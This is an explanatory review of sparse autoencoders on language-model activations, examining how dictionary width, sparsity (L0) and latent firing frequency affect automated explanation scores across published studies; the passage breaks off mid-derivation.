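# Effects of dictionary width, sparsity level and latent frequency on explanation scores

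## What are width, L0, firing frequency and explanation scores?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into many components, called latents. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each latent will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal vocabulary or the apostrophe in a contraction. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers have a second language model write a short description of each one. A latent's explanation score measures how well its description predicts when the latent is active.

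Explanation scores depend on the design of the SAE as well as on the individual latent. The relevant quantities are the total number of latents (width), the average number active at once (L0), and the share of text on which a given latent is active (its firing frequency). The average firing frequency across latents equals L0 divided by width, so it is hard to change one of the three while holding the others fixed.

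### Why decompose activations at all?

At every layer, a language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, which can be studied on its own, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond in several unrelated contexts and no short description fits them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition. On this view, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap. Pythia-70M, one of the small open models in the study, has a residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) of 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be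 mutually perpendicular. With more than 512, some must interfere with one another, and the interference is tolerable only if few of the concepts are present at once.

That condition also suggests a way to find the directions. If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, one can search for a list that allows every vector to be written this way. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, where the "dictionary" is the list, and an SAE is one way to solve it approximately.

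### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries and let $n$ be the number of hidden units. The encoder computes $n$ latent activations from $x$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the reconstruction. Training usually minimises a loss of the form

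$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ on codes that use too many latents, weighted by $\lambda$, which the researcher picks. The two terms conflict because, for a fixed training method and dictionary size, a sparser code typically gives a less accurate reconstruction (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*).

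The width $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues chose it as a multiple of $d$, so a dictionary twice the size of Pythia-70M's residual stream has 1,024 latents. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in $z$ per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The name comes from the L0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries of a vector. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, covers L0 values from 20 to 1,000 and describes 20 to 200 as the typical range.

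### How training sets L0

The number of active latents changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for training. The early ReLU SAEs instead use the L1 penalty, which sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the latent activations. A larger $\lambda$ produces a lower L0, but finding the exact L0 requires training the SAE and counting its active latents.

The substitute has a side effect. It penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the activations come out systematically too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage, and their Gated SAE limits it by splitting the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are on and the other how strongly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the equations:

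$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$z = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\pi(x)$. An extra loss term penalizes the error in reconstructing $x$ directly from the gate values, because the on/off step would otherwise leave the gate without a useful gradient. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as earlier SAEs to reconstruct $x$ comparably well.

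JumpReLU SAEs go back to one encoder and give each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because this count has no useful gradient, the JumpReLU paper estimates how the average loss would change if a threshold moved slightly, using the activations close to that threshold. It also describes a version that targets a chosen L0 with the penalty $\lambda(\|z\|_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$.

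TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, need no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others, so L0 is $k$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a training batch of $B$ tokens. The number of active latents can therefore vary between tokens, and *Priors in Time* (2025) writes the constraint as a mean of $k$ over the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so L0 on new text should be close to $k$ but not exactly equal to it.

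In a sweep over widths, a researcher using TopK can hold L0 exactly fixed as the dictionary gets wider. With an L1 penalty, L0 can change even if $\lambda$ stays the same. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between their runs of SAE types other than TopK to compare widths at equal L0.

### Firing frequencies add up to L0

The firing frequency of latent $i$, written $p_i$, is the share of tokens on which $z_i$ is above zero. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.

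L0 is the average, over tokens, of the number of active latents. That number is a sum of ones and zeros, one for each latent:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Dividing by the width gives the mean firing frequency:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. It holds for every type of SAE above, whether or not the latents fire independently, as long as L0 and the frequencies are measured on the same text.

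In an SAE with an L0 of 80 and 16,384 latents, the mean firing frequency is 80/16,384, or about 0.49% of tokens. With 65,536 latents, it is about 0.12%. Cutting L0 from 80 to 20 in the narrower SAE gives the same 0.12%. So if rare latents were easier to explain than common ones, scores would tend to rise with width and fall with L0, even if width and L0 affected scores only through frequency. Wider dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), but at constant L0 the mean frequency must fall as width increases, whether or not this happens.

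In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) list the L0 of SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. L0 ranges from 32 to 69 at a width of about 16,000, and from 30 to 66 at about 131,000. Dividing L0 by width gives mean firing frequencies of 0.20% to 0.42% in the narrower SAEs and 0.02% to 0.05% in the wider ones, about an eightfold difference.

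The mean firing frequency can be a poor guide to any particular latent, though. Suppose that in the SAE with an L0 of 80, 100 latents each fire on 20% of tokens. Together they account for 20 of the 80 latents active on an average token. The other 16,284 latents account for the remaining 60, so they fire on a mean of 0.37% of tokens. Researchers call latents that fire frequently dense, though the cutoff varies between studies. The JumpReLU study counted latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and, separately, those above 1%. In its SAEs of 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06%, or fewer than 80 latents, exceeded the 10% cutoff. Even 70 of them would account for at least seven active latents on an average token.

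Dead latents practically never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the JumpReLU study, count it as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. Dead latents contribute nothing to the sum of firing frequencies, so the mean over live latents is L0 divided by the number of live ones. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, so the mean firing frequency of its live latents was nearly three times L0 divided by the full width. In their own 16-million-latent SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

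Whether a latent looks dead also depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues ran the wider Gemma SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens, and on average 15% of latents at a layer never fired. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never fired. On a dataset closer to the training data, the figure was 1%, even with 256-token stretches. In the first run, 30% of latents fired 200 times or fewer. At an L0 of 40, the mean would be about 3,050 times, so these latents fired far less often than average.

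### From a latent to a description

To describe and score latents, Paulo and colleagues first run the language model and the SAE over those 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires. For one latent in their paper, the activating passages include phrases about something that will return to a previous level, wanting to circle back, and people forced to retreat.

Next, an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. Marks show the tokens on which the latent fired, and a list after each passage gives the activation strengths. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages share. For this latent, it wrote roughly that the latent responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

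Finally, a judge model receives the description along with other passages and uses it to predict which of them activate the latent. In this example, a passage about needing to go back fits the description, and one that names a baritone doesn't. In the main comparisons, the test set for each latent held 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 passages without activation. Other studies build their test sets differently, which can itself change the scores.

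The explanation also depends on which passages the explainer is given. Given only the passages that activated one latent most strongly, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it added colloquial uses of "buff" and the name Buffy, and the description's detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the broad sample led to a vague explanation about prepositions and possession, while the strongest activations showed a clear pattern of food and leftovers.

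### The explanation scores

The judge's task differs between measures, so the score it would get by guessing does too. Intruder detection has no explainer step, but it serves the same purpose as the other measures.

| Measure | What the judge receives | What it must answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and a passage | How strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation of about 0 |
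| Detection | A description and several passages | Which passages activate the latent | 50% if half of them do |
| Fuzzing | A description and passages with marked tokens | Whether the marked tokens fit the description | 50% if half the markings are right |
| Intruder detection | Four activating passages and one that is not, without a description | Which passage is the odd one out | 20% |

Simulation is the oldest of these. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed it for the neurons of GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write and judge the explanations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that the correlation served as a substitute, requiring less compute, for the more direct test of putting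 the predicted activations into the model and measuring how much its output changes.

Cunningham and colleagues applied simulation to SAEs. They rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and had GPT-4 describe each latent from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. A latent described as responding to the letter W and to words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than making no prediction.

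Detection is easier for the judge, which only has to identify the passages where the latent fires, not where in them it fires. Karvonen and colleagues use essentially this measure and call it automated interpretability. Fuzzing also tests location. Some passages have marks on the tokens that activated the latent, others have marks on the wrong tokens, and the judge has to tell which is which. Paulo and colleagues report that both measures cost at most a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. When they paired latents with random descriptions, the median score was 0.51 on each measure, almost exactly the score expected from guessing.

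An SAE with random weights is another sensible baseline besides guessing, because it has learned nothing about language. In the same study, such an SAE still had median scores of 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found a mean simulation score clearly above zero for a random JumpReLU SAE.

The scores agree only partly. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. Some disagreements are easy to understand. One latent fires on linking verbs such as "is" in certain contexts, and its description mentions the verbs but is vague about the contexts. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing, where the verbs are marked, but 0.43 on detection, where there are no marks and the judge finds linking verbs in all sorts of passages. Another latent fires on web addresses with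 query parameters. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation requires the judge to identify which parts of the address are active.

A description can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall, because it covers every activation, but low precision, because it also covers many passages where the latent does not fire. Simulation favours recall, so it tends to penalise such descriptions only lightly. Detection includes passages that do not activate the latent, so it penalises overly broad descriptions more, but only if those passages contain "stop".

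All of these measures depend on both how coherent the latent is and how well the explainer puts it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, designed intruder detection to remove the explainer's effect. The judge sees four passages on which the latent fires with similar strength and a fifth, the intruder, that activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose did the task by hand for 56 latents and got 65% right on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

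*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later extends the measure beyond language models to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. It counts a latent as interpretable if its accuracy is at least 0.5, a strict threshold given that chance is 0.2. The paper's released code also marks latents whose accuracy is significantly above chance, a weaker criterion that 61 of the 141 sampled latents meet.

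### Measures of reconstruction

Explanation scores say nothing about how much of the original activation the latents capture together. Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which researchers often divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's ability to predict the next token survives when $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$ inside the model:

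$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A reconstruction gives 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than zeros.

Replacing the residual stream with zeros is a very weak baseline, because it ruins the model's predictions almost completely. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

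## Do wider dictionaries get higher explanation scores?

Wider dictionaries get slightly higher explanation scores in most published comparisons. The main evidence comes from 2025 work on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A 2023 study of a much smaller model, with much narrower dictionaries, found almost no effect.

### An eightfold difference in width

Paulo and colleagues scored SAEs with about 16,000 and about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, using the same explainer and judge for both. The table gives the median score at each width, with the range containing the middle half of the latents in brackets. The two baselines are an SAE with random weights and the model's own neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token.

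| Scored units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| 32 most active neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| SAEs with 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| SAEs with 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The wider SAEs score 0.03 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. At either width, the middle half of the scores spans about 0.2, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random latent from the wider SAEs would score higher than a random latent from the narrower ones about 56% of the time on fuzzing and 57% on detection, compared with 50% if width had no effect.

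The gap is probably still real, because a median over hundreds of latents is much more stable than one latent's score. Paulo and colleagues describe a test set of more than 500 latents for comparisons of this kind. With 500 latents at each width, the gaps would be roughly 2.6 and 3.2 times their standard errors. That estimate covers only random variation in which latents were sampled. They had one SAE per layer at each width, and retraining the SAEs from a different random seed might also change the scores.

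Other choices in the same pipeline change the scores by similar amounts. For the wider SAEs, showing the explainer 40 passages instead of 10 raised both medians by 0.03. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter explainer with a 70-billion-parameter one raised fuzzing scores by 0.06 and detection scores by 0.04. A researcher comparing widths across two papers could therefore easily mistake a difference in prompts or explainers for an effect of width.

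L0 also differs between the two sets of SAEs. Averaged over the 42 layers, it is about 43 in the wider SAEs and 39 in the narrower ones, but the gap is much larger at some layers. At layer 1, L0 is 33 in the wider SAE and 69 in the narrower one. From layer 31 to layer 40, it is higher in the wider SAEs, at 49 to 54 compared with 32 to 35. The wider SAE has the higher L0 at 20 layers and the lower L0 at 22. If a lower L0 improves explanation scores, these differences could make the effect of width look larger than it is at some layers and smaller at others.

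Paulo and colleagues got their highest median scores, 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, from a still wider SAE, with 262,000 latents, on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. This result is consistent with a benefit from width but doesn't isolate it, because the language model is different and, unlike the Gemma SAEs, this SAE was trained on the same dataset that supplied the passages for scoring.

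### Sweeps over more than two widths

Comparing only two widths can't show whether the gain from a wider dictionary is steady or shrinking. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs at three widths, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used seven SAE designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Pythia-160M, and aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640 for each design and width.

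They scored 1,000 live latents per SAE, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and judge. For each latent, the judge saw 14 passages: two with the strongest activations, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. Paulo and colleagues used test sets that were half active and half inactive, so only the direction of the trend can be compared between the two studies, not the scores themselves.

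When Karvonen and colleagues averaged scores across SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, the averages generally rose with width, from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, in all seven designs. Such an average can mix the effects of width and L0, because SAEs of one width may cluster at lower L0 values. The researchers therefore also plotted the change from 16,000 to 65,000 latents separately at each level of L0.

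Even at a fixed L0, the average latent in the widest of these dictionaries fires one-sixteenth as often as in the narrowest. An SAE with 65,536 latents would need an L0 of 1,280 to match the mean firing frequency of one with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 80, and no SAE in the benchmark has an L0 that high. Higher scores in wider dictionaries could therefore come from better latents, or from rarer ones that happen to be easier to score.

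The amount of training also complicates the comparison between widths. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This is the natural way to make a comparison fair, but the average latent in a wider dictionary gets less training, because a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in the narrowest dictionary and about 610,000 times in the widest.

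If shorter effective training makes latents less coherent, training every SAE on the same number of tokens disadvantages the widest ones and understates the benefit of width. Karvonen and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and found that most of their metrics had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. But those checkpoints came from SAEs with 16,000 latents, and they warn that larger dictionaries may warrant longer training.

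Karvonen and colleagues extended the comparison to a million latents with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It offers widths of about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and one million at three layers each of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. Explanation scores improved consistently with width in both models. Karvonen and colleagues did not train these SAEs themselves, so equal training data is not guaranteed for them.

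The Gemma Scope series is the best of these comparisons for testing whether the gains level off, because its widest dictionaries are 64 times the size of its narrowest. Karvonen and colleagues report no plateau, but they present the scores as plots and describe the improvement as "consistent", which could still mean that it gets smaller with every step. The medians of Paulo and colleagues rise by about 0.01 per doubling of width on fuzzing and a little more on detection. No score can exceed 1, so the gains have to shrink at some point. I read these studies as showing only that scores keep rising up to about a million latents, and they establish the rate only between 16,000 and 131,000.

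### A measure without explanations

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, also found that wider SAEs do better, using a measure that involves neither written descriptions nor a judge model. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. The second story in each pair turns the subject into its opposite. In one pair, the first story describes a computer of unlimited power and the second describes a device that cannot add two numbers.

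For each pair, they average every latent's activation over each story. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two lists of averages, and let $\bar{I}$ be the mean of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. After some rescaling, they take two maxima over the latents $i$:

$$C = \max_i \left|V_{1,i} - V_{2,i}\right|$$

$$D = \max_i \left|V_{1,i} + V_{2,i} - \bar{I}_i\right|$$

$C$ is large if at least one latent separates the two stories, and $D$ is large if at least one latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. The final score is $C + D - 0.25\,S$, where the penalty $S$ grows as the code becomes less sparse.

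Gulko and colleagues applied this to 15 JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. The score rose consistently with width, and the widest SAEs had the highest values of $C$ and $D$ and the lowest penalty.

This result is hard to interpret because it relies on maxima. The maximum of a long list tends to be higher than that of a short one, even if the typical entry is the same. Suppose each latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of separating a given pair of stories by accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 34% with 4,096 latents and 99.9% with 65,536. An SAE could therefore score higher on this measure just by having more latents, even if a randomly chosen latent were no easier to explain.

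Gulko and colleagues tried averaging over latents instead, but the averages agreed less well with SAEBench. They also chose the penalty weight of 0.25 by agreement with SAEBench, which raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.71. The 15 SAEs in the width test were among those used for that comparison. CE-Bench is thus a low-compute approximation to SAEBench's scores, and its agreement on width adds little independent support.

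### An early study with no clear effect

In 2023, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found similar average simulation scores for dictionaries of different sizes on Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Even dictionaries with fewer than 512 latents scored well. The dictionaries in the study ranged from 256 to 4,096 latents, or half to eight times the size of the residual stream.

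The largest of these dictionaries is about as wide as the smallest in SAEBench, so the two sets of results hardly overlap in width. Scores could be flat up to a few thousand latents and then rise, but the two curves can't be joined because the language model also changes at that point.

Noise could also hide a small effect. In their main comparison with other methods, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 150 latents per dictionary. Five example latents from one of their dictionaries have scores from −0.11 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If that spread is typical, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.03, and a gain as small as the one in Gemma 2 9B could easily go undetected.

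Their choice of passages may also matter. The explainer saw only passages with some of a latent's strongest activations, and half of the scoring passages also had strong activations. A broad latent can look coherent in these passages, because its strongest activations may all come from one of its several themes. Splitting it into narrower latents would then improve the score very little. Paulo and colleagues sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, so a broad latent's weaker themes are more likely to lower its score.

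Finally, Cunningham and colleagues kept the L1 penalty constant across widths, so a change in L0 could have offset an effect of width.

None of this shows that their result was wrong for the dictionaries they tested. The result also did not lead them to prefer small dictionaries. Larger ones reconstructed the activations more accurately and their latents were about as interpretable, so they explained more of what the model was representing even without a rise in the average score.

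### What the additional latents represent

The extra latents in a wider dictionary can split concepts that a narrower one already represents, or they can represent new concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) observed both in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

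The smallest SAE has one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million SAE has two in its place, and the 34-million SAE has eleven, each for something more specific. Their directions in activation space are close to the original latent's. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting, a term from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer model. If the eleven latents never fired on the same token and together covered the same text as the original, each would fire one-eleventh as often on average.

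Splitting latents can raise or lower explanation scores. No short description fits a broad latent that covers several unrelated themes, and each of its narrower replacements should be easier to describe. A latent for San Francisco already has a simple description, but its eleven replacements may differ in ways that are hard to put into words, and the explainer might describe several of them as "San Francisco". Even that vague description could score well on detection, because random test passages seldom mention the city.

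The larger SAEs also contain concepts that the smallest one lacks. Near the San Francisco latents, Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in the 4-million and 34-million SAEs. They found no counterpart in the 1-million SAE, either in the same neighbourhood or among the latents closest to the group.

To find out which concepts get their own latent, they took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and picked the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described those latents, and a person checked whether any description singled out the concept. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the training data, which overcounts concepts whose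 names have other meanings, such as "lead".

Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}$$

The number of live latents grows more slowly than the width because the wider SAEs had a larger share of dead latents. The last column shows the approximate threshold based on the rule.

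| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live latents. Even the widest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

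A reconstruction can still include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could specify together, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state. A wider dictionary may replace such a combination with a single latent, which makes the concept easier to find without adding information about it.

Some of the added latents are also likely to be rare. The mean firing frequency of live latents is L0 divided by their number, so a concept at the threshold occurs about L0 times less often than the average latent fires. L0 was below 300 in all three SAEs. This comparison is rough, because a latent for a city may fire on several tokens per mention and on passages that describe the city without naming it.

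Latents this rare are difficult to score. If the same rule held for Gemma 2 9B, a concept at the threshold would appear in Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens about 610 times for an SAE with 16,384 latents and about 76 times for one with 131,072. A latent that fired only 76 times would have too few activating passages for their standard procedure, which needs 40 for the explainer and 100 for the judge.

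In Paulo and colleagues' sample, about 10% of latents in the narrower SAEs fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in the wider ones. They suggest that the wider SAEs learned more latents specific to their training data. The published medians may therefore be least informative about the rare latents that a wider dictionary adds.

A fair comparison may also require training wider dictionaries on more data, because they have latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. By that standard, SAEBench's widest dictionaries would need 16 times as many tokens as its narrowest to learn their rarest latents equally well.

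## Does a lower L0 raise explanation scores?

Scores tend to rise as L0 falls, at least among SAEs of the same width. But most studies that report this don't say how large the effect is. At a fixed width, a lower L0 also makes the average latent rarer, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit comes from the sparser code or the rarer latents. The best hint comes from a 2024 study of GPT-2 small, which includes pairs of SAEs whose L0 differs by a factor of about two while their latents fire about equally often.

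### Sweeps at a fixed width

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with an L0 of up to about 1,000, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. SAEs of the same design and width differed only in the sparsity level set for training. They conclude that a lower L0 "often helps human interpretability".

This claim is weaker than the one about width, where average scores generally rose in every design. It also covers a fifty-fold range of L0. It would hold whether scores improved only as L0 fell from 800 to 100 or kept improving down to 20, so it is little help in choosing between 40 and 80.

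The benchmark also includes a much denser baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Karvonen and colleagues treated each direction as a latent. Nearly all of these latents are active on every token, so L0 is about 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, the number of dimensions in its residual stream. The Gemma Scope SAEs scored significantly higher than PCA, but density may not be the main reason, because PCA also has far fewer directions than an SAE.

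Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ran a similar sweep on the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, using five designs and L0 values of about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. Under SAEBench's scoring procedure, scores were highest at lower L0, for example in TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs, and declined gradually as more latents became active. Each SAE's score averages only 100 latents, so small differences between neighbouring L0 values could be noise.

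The mean firing frequency in these SAEs rises from 0.31% of tokens at an L0 of 50 to 5.0% at an L0 of 820. This changes the judge's task because random passages can also count as active. As in SAEBench, the judge sees four active passages and ten random ones. Wang and colleagues make each passage a window of 21 tokens, and they count a random passage as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum on any token.

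If firing were spread evenly over the text and every activation exceeded that cutoff, the average latent would fire in about 6% of random windows at an L0 of 50 and about 66% at an L0 of 820. A judge that always answered "inactive" would then be right 67% of the time at the lower L0 and 24% at the higher one. The shift for a typical latent is probably smaller, because activations cluster and a few dense latents pull up the mean. Still, random windows contain more activations at a high L0. Many of these are probably weak, and a description written mostly from the strongest activations may not cover them.

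Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether SAEs with higher explanation scores are also better for steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. They compared SAEs in pairs and computed Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the SAE with the higher explanation score always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and about 0 if explanation scores and steering performance are unrelated.

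| L0 | Kendall's tau between explanation score and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

A tau of 0.54 means that the two rankings put about 77% of pairs in the same order. With only 15 SAEs at each level, chance could easily produce values as far from zero as 0.37, so only the first result is clearly different from zero. Each level also mixes SAEs from three language models, and differences between those models could explain part of the agreement. If the pattern is real, a high L0 both lowers explanation scores and makes them less informative about steering.

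### Explanations made of token patterns

Gao and colleagues varied width and L0 together. They produced explanations with an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a 2023 technique that describes a unit by the short token sequences that activate it. The improved version needs no language model to write or judge the explanations. They wanted a method that used little enough compute to measure precision as well as recall.

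The procedure for one latent has four steps. The examples are for a hypothetical latent that fires on "stop" after a negative contraction.

1. Take a passage that activates the latent and find the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. From "she said we really don't stop", this might leave "don't stop".
2. Replace each remaining token with a padding token, one at a time. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Here, the pattern might become any token followed by "'t stop", which would also match "can't stop".
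3. Insert a padding token at the beginning to find out whether the activation depends on the pattern's absolute position in the text.
4. Repeat this for up to 16 randomly chosen activations and combine the resulting patterns into one explanation.

Recall is the share of up to 16 further activations that the patterns match, and precision is how often the latent fires where the patterns match.

TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small were generally easiest to explain when they had more latents in total (larger $n$) and fewer active ones (smaller $k$). Both changes lower the mean firing frequency, $k/n$, so one would expect the same trend if frequency alone mattered.

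The SAE with 2,048 latents and 512 active ones was an exception. Its latents fire 25% of the time on average, and many fire much more often. Gao and colleagues found these latents easy to explain on average, but for a trivial reason.

Neuron to Graph's precision and recall depend only on whether a latent is on or off. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the explanation is simply that it fires on every token. The explanation catches every activation, so its recall is 1. Its precision is $p$, because that is how often the prediction is correct. The F1 score, a standard way to combine the two, is

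$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

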